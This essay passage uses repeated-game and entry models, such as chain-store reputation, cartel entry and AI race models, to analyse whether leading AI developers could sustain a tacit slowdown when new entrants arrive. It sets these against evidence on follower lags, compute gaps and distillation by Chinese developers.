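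The proof in Wolitzky (2024), *Lecture 9* of a graduate course at MIT, works by counting surprises, meaning fights that entrants had thought less likely than not. In a chain-store game with b at 0.5, an entrant comes in only if it thinks the chance of a fight is at most one half. If entrants begin with a 1 percent belief that the monopolist always fights, each surprise more than doubles that belief by Bayes' rule. After six surprises it is above 64 percent, and nobody enters any more. Even if all six come at the start, those periods account for only 6 percent of the value of the whole game to a monopolist with a discount factor of 0.99. At 0.95 they account for 26 percent, so building a reputation is much more worthwhile for a very patient firm.

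### Why the response has to arrive in time

A reputation for fighting deters the chain-store entrants because an entrant that is fought takes a loss in the round it enters. Reputation would not help an incumbent in the base example. Suppose a single incumbent meets a short-run entrant, both choose at once, and both have the payoffs in the original table. Racing is the entrant's best reply whether it expects the incumbent to pace or race. An incumbent with a reputation for pacing would therefore get 2, while one with a reputation for racing would get 6, which it could have had without a reputation.

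The order of moves can change this. Fudenberg and colleagues open their paper with a prisoner's dilemma in which the short-run player moves first and the long-run player answers within the same round. With the payoffs from the base example, an entrant that expects the incumbent to copy it earns 10 by pacing and 6 by racing, so it paces. The incumbent could earn 16 by cheating an entrant that had paced, but later entrants would see its record and race. A discount factor of 0.6 is enough to deter the incumbent. If the short-run player moves second, the long-run player can't punish it within the round, so the short-run player still cheats.

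Deterrence can also work when neither side moves first. Kreps and Wilson find almost the same deterrence in a version of the chain-store game in which both sides choose at once, since an aggressive monopolist still hurts that round's entrant. Deterrence depends on the entrant expecting a response while it still cares about its earnings, and on that response changing which action is most profitable for it.

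The threat of retaliation won't deter every entrant. Kreps and Wilson call an entrant strong if it gains from entry even when the monopolist is sure to fight, and Milgrom and Roberts also allow for entrants whose alternatives are so poor that they enter even when retaliation is certain. A developer that builds an AI model for prestige or national security could be strong in this sense.

### What an AI incumbent could do to an entrant

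The established firms that Milgrom and Roberts describe mostly used prices against new entrants. Shipping lines undercut newcomers with "fighting ships", and IBM adjusted its prices and products when other manufacturers began selling equipment that plugged into its computers. The AI counterparts below are inferences, and the reputation papers contain no evidence on how well any of them would work.

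An incumbent could cut the price of its existing models on the day an entrant launched. This would affect the entrant immediately without advancing the frontier. It would hurt a startup that depends on sales much more than a project that gives its model away or a government that never meant to sell one. It would also be expensive for incumbents already losing money, as OpenAI reportedly was in 2026.

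The incumbent could also cut off the entrant's access to its models. If the entrant relies on distillation, this could hurt it before it had a product to launch. But the incumbent would have to identify the entrant among its customers, and the threat would do little to deter a developer that trained its model in some other way or had already collected the outputs it needed. Fines or the loss of a licence could also come in time, but only a government can impose them.

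An incumbent could also release a finished model that it had been holding back. This is the quickest way to respond with better technology, because the model is already trained. But if the incumbent held it back over safety, releasing it would sacrifice the safety that restraint was meant to protect. Training a stronger model from scratch has the same drawback and takes longer. An entrant that wanted one successful launch or a quick sale might be gone by the time the new model was ready.

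The best argument for threatening to race is that a credible threat seldom has to be carried out. Milgrom and Roberts expect predation to be rare because a firm's reputation keeps out all but the toughest entrants. But building that reputation may take several fights, up to six in the calculation above, and strong entrants would provoke more. In the chain-store game, each fight costs the monopolist 1 and then ends, but when the fight is a race, every test of the threat advances the frontier and endangers even people outside the contest.

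Racing against an entrant would also endanger the restraint between incumbents. To the other incumbents, a developer that speeds up to punish a newcomer looks much like one that is cheating them, and a cheater would have good reason to claim it was punishing the newcomer. They would have to judge its motive, perhaps from noisy evidence, and a mistake could start the race they were all trying to avoid. Price cuts carry less of this risk because they don't require a more capable model.

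### Limits to reputation when there are several incumbents

The chain store is the only incumbent in its market, while AI has several. If one of them pays for a price war that keeps an entrant out, the others share the benefit, so each would prefer that another fight it. The standard theorems do not settle what happens then, because they concern a single long-run player building a reputation. Wolitzky describes games with two such players as "subtle and not well-understood". In one example from the lecture, a 1997 result of Cripps and Thomas, two equally patient players each earn 1 if both choose the same good action and 0 otherwise. Each might be a type that always chooses that action, but if the chance of this is small and both players are very patient, there are equilibria in which both earn almost nothing. AI incumbents could likewise fail to establish an outcome by reputation, even if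 they all want it.

Reputations can also wear out. Wolitzky explains that when others see a player's actions only through noisy signals, a player with a strong reputation can lapse occasionally without losing it, because they attribute the lapse to chance. But the player lapses repeatedly, and others eventually learn what it is really like. An incumbent known for responding to every entrant could gradually lose that reputation if outsiders couldn't be sure what it had done.

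An entrant that keeps coming back has its own reputation to protect. Kreps and Wilson study a single entrant with many chances to enter, when neither side knows how tough the other is. The result resembles a game of chicken, in which each side keeps fighting at a loss, hoping the other will give in first. An entrant with only one chance has little reason to fight for a reputation. Deterrence by racing would therefore be most dangerous against a persistent newcomer, such as a government determined to show that nobody can keep it out, because the fight would be a prolonged race.

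All of this assumes that the incumbent survives each entry. The chain store does, because each entrant takes only one local market. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (Luo 2024) shows that reputation may be useless even to a very patient incumbent if a successful entrant can drive it out for good. For example, if each entry carries a 20 percent chance of ending the incumbent's business, an incumbent that must fight six entrants before the others take it seriously has only a 26 percent chance of lasting that long. Luo proves that reputation becomes effective again if the incumbent values the future enough, after allowing for the risk of exit, and if entrants with the same beliefs about the incumbent act in the same way. An AI incumbent could fail the first condition, no matter how patient its managers were, if it thought the next entrant might be first to build self-improving systems and then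 stay ahead for good.

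## The case that entrants will undo an unenforced slowdown

On the most pessimistic view of entry, tacit restraint fails even if the incumbents are patient and trust each other. A newcomer has nothing to protect, so it races. The incumbents foresee this and stop holding back before the newcomer arrives. Their slowdown also attracts newcomers, and each additional developer might abandon the restraint.

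### Nothing to protect

A trigger strategy deters a breach by threatening to lower the breaching firm's later payoffs. In the base example, an incumbent that breaches falls from 10 a round to 6. Suppose a startup well behind the frontier earns 1 a round for as long as it stays there. If it races, draws level and provokes everyone else into racing, it earns 6. The startup earns more under the punishment than it does by holding back, so the threat does not deter it. Patience doesn't help, because a patient startup puts more value on the later rounds in which it would earn 6. This argument is therefore stronger than the one about short-run players, which assumes that the entrant ignores the future.

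Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar conclusion, even in a model where the two firms can pace. In their pacing strategy, the leader may stop and wait, but the follower always races until it catches up. Disaster risk in the model depends only on the more advanced firm, so a follower can raise its own profit without adding to that risk.

Once the two firms are level, however, both hold back unless the frontier is already too far ahead of safety work. The pessimist therefore has to explain why a real entrant would keep racing after catching up. Its investors may have funded it to take the lead, or its founders may not believe the danger is real.

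### Restraint that fails before anyone arrives

Suppose that after each round an entrant arrives with probability q and ends restraint for good, so that both incumbents race and earn 6 a round from then on. Racing gives them 6 a round in any case, so only earnings above 6 affect the comparison.

- Keep pacing: 4 + 4δ(1 − q) + 4δ²(1 − q)² + … = 4/(1 − δ(1 − q))
- Race now: 16 − 6 = 10, once

Pacing pays at least as well when 4 ≥ 10(1 − δ(1 − q)), which gives

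δ(1 − q) ≥ 0.6.

The chance of entry, q, reduces the weight incumbents give to future payoffs, just as greater impatience would. The table gives the highest q at which incumbents would still pace, and the last column repeats the calculation for Dal Bó and Fréchette's stricter test, which requires δ(1 − q) to be at least 0.71.

| Discount factor | Highest chance of entry per round | Average wait for an entrant at that chance | Highest chance under the stricter test |
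|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 37% | 2.7 rounds | 25% |
| 0.9 | 33% (one third) | 3 rounds | 21% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 4 rounds | 11% |
| 0.7 | 14% (one seventh) | 7 rounds | none |

Even a perfectly patient incumbent abandons pacing once q exceeds 40 percent. Permanent entry is much more damaging than an entrant that appears for a single round. A 50 percent chance of a single-round entrant raises the required discount factor to 0.75, whereas a 50 percent chance of permanent entry makes pacing impossible.

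This can happen without any entry, because q is what the incumbents expect. If both believed that a well-funded newcomer was likely within a year or two, they could start racing even if the newcomer then failed to raise its money.

The calculation assumes that entry ends restraint. But as the example with the loss L showed, incumbents can keep pacing beside an entrant that causes them only a small loss. So q should cover only entrants strong enough to make pacing pointless, and there are far fewer of those than there are AI startups.

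### The gap that slowing leaves

So far q has been fixed, but restraint could itself raise it. A cartel that keeps prices high makes its market more attractive to outsiders. The title of Joseph Harrington's *Collusion and Predation under (Almost) Free Entry* (1989) names the two questions such a cartel faces: whether it can keep colluding once newcomers enter, and whether it can drive them out.

In the simplest pricing model, collusion is harder to sustain with more firms. Each round, n firms split a monopoly profit M equally. A firm that undercuts the others takes all of M once, and the price war that follows leaves every firm with no profit. Staying in the cartel is worth M/(n(1 − δ)), where δ is the discount factor, so no firm gains by cheating as long as n is at most 1/(1 − δ). If δ is 0.9, the cartel can have at most ten members.

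If the cartel makes room for every entrant, the tenth member's share is worth exactly M over the cartel's lifetime. Firms therefore keep joining until there are ten, provided that entry costs less than M. An eleventh would start the price war. A firm that understands this expects to earn nothing by becoming the eleventh, so it stays out if entry costs anything at all. If entry is completely free, it loses nothing by trying. Collusion can therefore survive almost free entry in this model, provided that outsiders believe an eleventh entrant would start the price war.

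The economics of cartels therefore supports the pessimist less than one might expect. The pessimist's case is stronger for AI, though this application is an inference, because a race threatens newcomers less than a price war does. A price war leaves an entrant with nothing, whereas a racer in the base example still earns 6 a round. If a third racer earned the same, its future earnings would be worth 60 at a discount factor of 0.9, and only an entry cost above that would keep it out. The incumbents could cede some customers to the newcomer, but this would not oblige it to slow down.

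A slowdown also makes catching up more profitable. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls as its rival's capability grows. If the same holds for an entrant, the entrant earns more at any given level of capability when the incumbents have held back.

A slowdown also lets entrants catch up sooner. If the incumbents halve their speed, an entrant that is 12 months behind and advances at their old speed will draw level after 24 months. The frontier will then be 12 months behind where it would have been. If the incumbents stop altogether, the entrant will draw level after 12 months, and the delay will again be 12 months. However much the incumbents slow down, the delay they gain before such an entrant catches them can't exceed their initial lead.

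If the gap keeps shrinking, q should rise as the slowdown goes on. This can end restraint much earlier than the entrant's own progress would suggest. If incumbents with a discount factor of 0.9 both know that q will pass one third next year and stay there, they race now, for the same reason that players in a repeated game defect before a known last round.

### More developers, more chances of a breach

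Suppose each developer independently has a 5 percent chance of breaking restraint in a given period. With five developers, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 percent. With twenty, it is 64 percent. To keep the overall chance at 5 percent with twenty developers, each developer's own chance would have to be about a quarter of 1 percent.

Developers' decisions are not independent, because they read the same research and watch each other. If they all judged the danger in the same way, adding more developers would make much less difference. A breach by a developer far behind the frontier might not matter at all. The 64 percent figure is therefore more useful as an illustration of how quickly small risks add up than as an estimate.

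There is also reason to expect breaches from people who mean well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes several people who share a goal, any one of whom can take an action that affects everybody. Each judges the action's value with some error. If each acts on their own judgement, one overly optimistic person is enough for the action to go ahead, so the group acts more often than it should, a problem the paper calls the unilateralist's curse.

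For example, suppose an action would do 1 unit of harm, and each person's estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16 percent chance of mistakenly thinking the action beneficial. The chance that someone takes it is 58 percent with five people and 97 percent with twenty.

Entry could make this worse, since the people most likely to start an AI company during a slowdown are those who think the slowdown unnecessary. Bostrom and colleagues propose that each person give weight to what the others think and not act alone. Incumbents who already talk to each other might manage this, but they cannot consult a company that doesn't exist yet. The comparison fits the release of an open-weight model best, because nobody can undo the release, whereas a developer that has started to race could still slow down.

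In most formal models of AI races, the number of competitors affects the level of danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models several teams that trade safety for speed as each tries to build the first transformative AI. It finds that extra teams can increase the danger, especially when winning depends more on taking risks than on skill.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI). When the industry's fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they put more of it into speed and less into safety, so total speed and the risk of doom both rise. An entrant that takes staff and computer chips from incumbents fits this case better than a government that brings new money. But the paper also finds that a cautious public developer can improve matters in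 some circumstances, so the effect of entry depends on who enters.

As Fudenberg and Koh note, the firms in both of these models decide only once. No firm can respond to another's breach, so the models show how extra competitors affect a race in which tacit restraint was never possible.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) does let teams respond to their rivals. Teams need a certain number of rounds to reach a large prize. A safe team moves at speed 1 and pays a small cost each round. An unsafe team pays nothing and moves at a higher speed s, but a disaster wipes out its earnings with probability p. Some teams are always safe, some are never safe, and some are conditionally safe, meaning they begin safely and then copy what their rival did in the previous round. The simulated teams tend to imitate whoever is earning more and do not reason about the future.

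In a short race, the prize outweighs everything earned along the way. Two safe teams each expect half of it. So do two unsafe teams, but they finish s times faster and escape disaster with probability 1 − p. Both teams are therefore better off if both are safe when p is above 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe team takes the whole prize from a safe one, so against a rival that is equally likely to be either, safety pays only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe teams are 50 percent faster, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. When the risk of disaster lies between them, all teams would be better off if all were safe, but they drift towards being unsafe.

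With N teams, the upper threshold becomes

1 − 1/(sN(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)).

The upper threshold is 94 percent for five teams and 99 percent for twenty. The lower threshold stays at 33 percent, so with twenty teams, almost any risk above 33 percent makes safety worthwhile for the group but not for the individual team. Han and colleagues explain that a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, which then wins.

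Conditionally safe teams do no better in a short race than teams that are always safe, because the unsafe team already has its lead by the time they respond. Catching unsafe teams doesn't help much either, because they lose only a round's earnings and can still win the prize. The thresholds also stay the same if the safe teams, too, lose their earnings in a disaster.

In long races, however, the earnings along the way outweigh the prize. If nobody ever exposes unsafe teams in such a race, conditionally safe teams prevail when p exceeds the cost of safety as a share of each round's total market, regardless of how many teams compete. Han and colleagues' model therefore supports the pessimist only if the race is short and has a decisive prize, as it might if the first developer to build self-improving systems stayed ahead for good.

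The result also depends on who competes with whom. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models the same race on networks. When each developer competed only with its four neighbours on a grid, the results hardly changed. But when a few developers had many connections and most had few, unsafe behaviour became much less common, in short races as well as long ones. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could influence a whole population by targeting a small, well-connected minority. The AI industry has a few dominant companies, but a newcomer at the frontier would compete with all of them at once, which is closer to the original model.

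### Who is expected to press ahead

Many people argue that slowing down is pointless because someone else will press ahead. Fudenberg and Koh trace versions of this argument to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Tyler Cowen. These three mostly worry about existing rivals.

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen's main fear is that China will achieve global dominance in AI. He welcomes newcomers, and wants governments to let AI startups build as fast as they can.

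Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* dismisses hopes of an international safety treaty with the words "This seems fanciful to me". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes this line before disputing the idea that nobody can stop. Aschenbrenner is describing a world in which the American and Chinese governments have both become convinced that AGI is coming. That scenario is closer to entry, since a government that becomes ambitious after companies have begun to slow down counts as an entrant. But Aschenbrenner expected AI companies to become part of a government-led security project, as TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026) recounts, so his governments would be taking over existing developers rather than starting new ones.

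The same digest summarises a March 2026 column in which Cowen argued that the United States should accelerate rather than nationalise its AI companies, or it would lose the arms race. That argument also concerns an established rival. Another column, from the summer, is closer to an argument about entrants. Asked what could stop AI or slow it significantly, Cowen answered "Not much." He thinks that one or more of the big AI companies might go bankrupt but that the foundations on which they build their models would survive, much as Amazon and Google kept growing after the dot-com crash. If he is right, the technology doesn't depend on any particular company, and a newcomer could continue the work of one that failed or hesitated. This is an inference from the column, in which Cowen explains why AI would continue but doesn't discuss whether incumbents could restrain each other.

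An established rival can be part of tacit restraint because it has a position to lose, and the others can watch it and respond to what it does. Evidence that China would not wait is about a known long-run player, so it doesn't show that unknown newcomers would defeat a slowdown that all the known players had joined.

### How soon, and how close to the frontier

The weakest premise, and the one the rest of the argument depends on, is that entrants will arrive soon and at the frontier. A startup that races but stays far behind does not advance the frontier, and an entrant that takes ten years to arrive gives patient incumbents little reason to stop holding back today.

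Estimates of how far behind the followers are vary enormously. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between American and Chinese frontier models at roughly two to three months, down from 12 to 14, although the United States tightened its controls on chip exports in the meantime. It adds that four of the six most-used models on the April 2026 leaderboard of OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. (Popularity is weaker evidence than the gap, because low prices attracted many of those users.)

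Anthropic agrees that Chinese developers are close behind, but attributes this to evasion of export controls and distillation of American models. It argues that if the United States and its allies dealt with both, they might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Anthropic would benefit from such a policy, and the longer lead is its forecast of what the policy could achieve.

By the earlier calculation, developers with a lead of two to three months could delay by only that long before a follower that kept to the old pace caught up. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, which would use up the whole lead that Anthropic thinks possible. On the Asia Society's figures, a slowdown limited to American companies looks close to useless unless their Chinese followers slow down too.

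But both estimates concern developers already in the race, so neither measures how long a company founded tomorrow would need to catch up. Meta had been building models for years when it caught up with the leaders in 2026. If newcomers needed an average of five years, the chance of one arriving in any given year would be about 20 percent. With one-year rounds and a discount factor of 0.9, incumbents could still sustain restraint even under the stricter test, though only barely.

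## The case that entrants follow the leaders and will slow with them

On a more hopeful view than the pessimist's, few entrants can set their own pace. Training a frontier model costs more than most entrants can raise, and those that come close to the frontier get there by learning from the leaders' models. If the leaders slow down, these entrants have less to learn from, so they slow down too. As long as the leaders could trust one another, they would then need neither a treaty with the entrants nor a way to punish them.

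If this is right, both of the pessimist's quantities stay small. The loss L is low because a follower that remains well behind takes few customers from an incumbent that slows down. The chance q that an entrant ends restraint does not rise as the slowdown goes on, because entrants do not catch up.

Nobody can study future entrants yet, so the evidence comes mostly from Chinese companies and open-weight projects that were already competing in 2026. Like a future startup, they have far less compute than the leaders, but they are a poor guide to how a government or company with as much money as the incumbents would behave.

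### Pacing by one country

In August 2026, mtslive asked in *America First* whether the United States could pace AI progress alone. Opponents of a slowdown often warn that China would overtake the United States, and some also attribute Chinese progress to copying American models. These claims are hard to reconcile. A company that needs to copy American models to improve can keep up with them, but it has nothing new to copy once they stop improving. Slowing American progress alone might therefore slow progress everywhere, without a treaty.

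The evidence for this was thin, as mtslive admitted. It consisted mostly of "a few interesting tweets", including one researcher's rough guess at what had contributed to Kimi K3. The essay acknowledged that American companies had adopted techniques from Chinese ones and called the whole argument speculation. It ended with a wish for a statistic showing the share of each foreign model that derives from the public capabilities of American models.

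Under part of the proposal, American companies could release new capabilities more slowly while their internal work went on much as before. This would preserve their lead and give followers less to copy, but it would not count as pacing, because the frontier includes unreleased systems and would keep advancing. The signatories of the July letter feared what AI might do inside the companies, and slower releases would not reduce that danger.

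A country acting alone must also get its own leading companies to slow down. Meta has refused, so the United States would still need a law unless Meta changed its mind.

### Compute and the ways around it

*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, explains in detail why followers stay behind. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more. The gap is similar for individual models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-5, a figure it labels speculative. Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴, about an eleventh as many, to train Kimi K2.5.

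One way to get more out of scarce compute is to invent better methods. Scarcity encourages this, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has produced several admired techniques. But new ideas need testing, and AI companies use more compute for experiments than for final training runs. The leaders also pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Epoch AI therefore thinks the leaders probably innovate faster. This supports the hopeful view, because invention is the only one of the three routes that could take a follower past the leaders.

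Copying ideas takes fewer resources. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, several other developers followed within months, some using several times less training compute. But even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would make further progress in the meantime. The leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their models.

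Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, helps most. Training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 reduced the compute needed to reach a given score on a science benchmark several-fold, and reduced it far more on a mathematics benchmark. Gains on single benchmarks exaggerate the benefit, so Epoch AI looked at broader sets of tasks and tentatively concluded that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold. Distillation also takes little data. About 4 billion tokens (short fragments of text) are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

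Distillation also has limits. On a mathematics competition, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 percent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6, and one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9. The leaders can also keep their best models private. A follower that wants its model to reason well on many kinds of task will probably need to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI concludes that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably cannot fully make up the difference, although it calls its evidence limited and does not rule out a breakthrough. Copying and distillation depend on the leaders, so a slowdown by the leaders would remove much of what keeps the followers close. However, the followers would still have their compute and could keep buying chips while the leaders waited.

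The leaders' advantage may also shrink if they limit the use of their own models to speed up their research. Epoch AI expects them to use models this way, which could widen the gap even if the difference in compute stayed the same. Followers could not copy this advantage. The July letter asked for tools to pace this kind of work.

Open weights also complicate the argument about cost. A startup can now begin with the published weights of Kimi K3 and get within months of the frontier without paying for the original training, though it still needs compute to go further.

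### What the followers owe to distillation

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It does not discuss a slowdown, but it is the best official support for the hopeful view. The three US agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (another name for Zhipu AI) of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They called distillation the "core" of these companies' strategy and wrote that it had significantly shortened development and reduced its cost.

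According to Just Security, Microsoft researchers had already seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service in 2024. China's Ministry of Commerce called the September claims groundless and described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

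Neither side established how much distillation contributes. The agencies' summary gives the volume of text the companies took, but not how much weaker their models would be without it. Billions of tokens are at least enough to matter, judging by the 4 billion that suffice for DeepSeek-R1.

Kimi K3 is the best-studied case, and analysts have drawn opposite conclusions from it. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). It did much worse when two government institutes, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested its hacking skills. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, on average, while the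 best American models reached 28.5. Given 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser, K3 never ran code of its own choosing, while the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws, on average.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* treats this unevenness as support for the distillation claims. Distillation could explain it, because the public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with attacks, which leaves a follower less to copy. But Moonshot might also have used its limited compute to train other skills, or chosen to publish benchmarks that favored its model.

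The newsletter Interconnects, by contrast, judged from K3's overall quality that distillation had contributed relatively little at most. Moonshot reported that changes to K3's design and training made it about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor, K2, at turning compute into capability. If most of K3's progress came from such changes, Moonshot would keep improving while American companies waited.

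A crackdown on distillation could make a slowdown both easier and harder. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported in April that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, doubted that abilities built on distillation would last as companies got better at detecting it. According to Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026), a crackdown combined with chip controls might leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. A longer lead gives the incumbents more time, but a follower that lost access to American outputs would have to rely on its own research, so it would slow down less when the Americans did.

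### How far behind the followers are

Most measurements of the lag look backwards. They take a follower's newest model and find out when the leaders first released one as good.

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own set of benchmarks, some unpublished. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, which scaling01 used to place Kimi K3. For hacking skills, *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports the results of 70 AISI tests, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) gives a later figure from Epoch AI. The newest measurements, from 3 December, are in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) and use another combined index.

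| Source | Date in 2026 | Follower and field | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May | best open-weight models, general | 4 months on average |
| Clark | July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01 | July | Kimi K3, general | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Barry | October | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
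| Raschka | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general | 93 days |
| Raschka | December | Amazon Ergo, general | 177 days |

Most of these lags are shorter than in earlier years. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, and never by less than four. But the lag has not shrunk steadily. Raschka finds that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days, Kimi K3 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.

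The shorter estimates may understate how far behind the followers are. V4 Pro was about two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, but eight months behind in CAISI's tests. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. If that applies to Kimi K3.1 Pro, its measured lag of three months is really closer to six.

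A fairly stable lag could mean that the followers depend on the leaders. It could also mean that the followers' compute has grown about as fast as the leaders', which is Epoch AI's tentative explanation. Followers would slow down with the leaders if they relied on copying, but not if they relied on their own growing compute. Data from years when the leaders moved quickly cannot show which explanation is right.

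scaling01 suspects that Kimi K3 seemed to catch up in the summer of 2026 because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their most capable models. If so, the followers closed the visible gap while the leaders slowed their releases, which is weak evidence against the view that entrants will slow with the leaders. It is weak because Moonshot must have trained K3 largely using what it had learned before the delays, and the leaders' unreleased models may have been as far ahead as ever.

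For a slowdown, the more useful measure is how long a follower would need to reach today's frontier. scaling01 projected that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected users in April, after 8.6 months and Z.AI after 8.8 months. Both figures are much longer than K3's backward-looking lag. Epoch AI's figures show a similar difference. On average, the best open-weight models were four months behind but 8 index points short. Epoch AI has measured the frontier's usual pace since late 2024 at 14 points a year, and at that pace 8 points represent almost seven months of progress.

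### A rich company reaches the frontier

Meta's return to the frontier tests whether cost keeps entrants out. In April, its Muse Spark model matched the Epoch AI index scores of models that Anthropic and OpenAI had released two months earlier. In July, Interconnects ranked Meta sixth among AI developers, below Moonshot and Z.AI, but by October Meta had caught up.

A company as rich as Meta can therefore enter the market, and Meta did so in the same months that OpenAI was pausing some of its training. One case is not enough to establish whether those pauses helped, and nobody outside Meta knows how much it learned from its rivals' models. But Meta did not slow down when the most cautious leader did. Rivals would also find it hard to punish Meta through prices because, according to Patience (2026) in *Patience on AI*, it makes no money directly from its new models.

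Money doesn't guarantee success. Amazon can afford frontier training too, but its Ergo model was about six months behind in December. Google slipped to seventh in the July ranking, although Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, placed it closer to the frontier in October than it had been since February.

The cost of training has so far kept startups from reaching the frontier, but not from getting close to it. Thinking Machines released its first model in July, and Interconnects judged it strong but not in the same class as Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot came within months of the frontier after raising far less money than the American leaders. If the frontier stopped moving, a startup that close might catch up.

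### When the leaders slow more than the follower

How much a follower slows when the leaders slow depends on how much of its progress comes from copying them. Suppose the leaders normally make one month of progress each month, and a follower six months behind them moves at the same speed. A share *a* of the follower's progress comes from copying the leaders, and the rest from its own research and compute. If the leaders slow to speed *s*, copying slows in proportion, so the follower's speed becomes (1 − *a*) + *as*.

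If leaders with a six-month lead halve their speed, a follower that owes half its progress to copying them slows only to three-quarters of the original pace. It gains a quarter of a month on the leaders every month and draws level after 24 months. By then the leaders have made 12 months of progress instead of 24, so they have delayed the frontier by a year, twice their original lead.

In general, the gap closes by (1 − *a*)(1 − *s*) each month, while the delay grows by 1 − *s*. If the lead is *G* months, then by the time the follower draws level the leaders have gained a delay of

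*G*/(1 − *a*).

The delay does not depend on the leaders' speed, so if they slow more sharply, the same delay comes sooner. With no copying, the delay equals the lead, as in the pessimist's calculation. The table gives the delay for three leads, which roughly span the measurements above.

| Share of progress from copying | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 9-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |
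| half | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| three quarters | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |
| nine tenths | 30 months | 60 months | 90 months |

Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. With a three-month lead, the leaders get one extra year only if copying accounts for three quarters of the follower's progress. With a nine-month lead, they get one year if copying accounts for a quarter of that progress, and two years if it accounts for five eighths. The missing statistic that mtslive wished for would therefore help a lot in judging whether one country can pace the frontier alone.

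Once the follower catches up, it has nobody left to copy and must rely on its own research. In the example, this reduces its speed to 0.5, the same as the leaders', so it does not pull ahead. Leaders who slow down can stay level with any follower whose own research is no faster than their reduced pace. If they stop completely, any follower that does research at all will eventually pass them. This is a reason to prefer Amodei's proposal, which slows training without halting it, to a complete pause.

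The calculation favors the leaders by assuming that copying slows as soon as they do. A follower six months behind still has six months of the leaders' ideas and outputs to absorb. Even a follower that only copied could catch up with leaders who had stopped, though it could not pass them. Catching up could be enough to end restraint, because an equal rival can take far more customers from a pacing incumbent than a rival far behind can. In the base example, joint pacing fails once the loss L reaches 4.

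The followers might also overtake leaders who had not slowed down. Interconnects notes that a model trained by distillation can outperform its teacher, and suggests that trying to catch up might sometimes produce stronger models than trying to invent the next advance. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives trends in the length of task, in human working time, that models can complete half the time. This length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, and the open models are about 4.4 months behind. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. On Epoch AI's broader index, however, the trend lines that scaling01 fitted to the best American and Chinese models never cross.

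## The case that shared danger will restrain newcomers too

A newcomer that catches up with the leaders has nobody left to copy, and it may also have a reason to stop there. A disaster that destroyed the AI industry would destroy the newcomer's business too. If the danger is great enough, a developer that cares only about profit might hold back even without a law or agreement requiring it.

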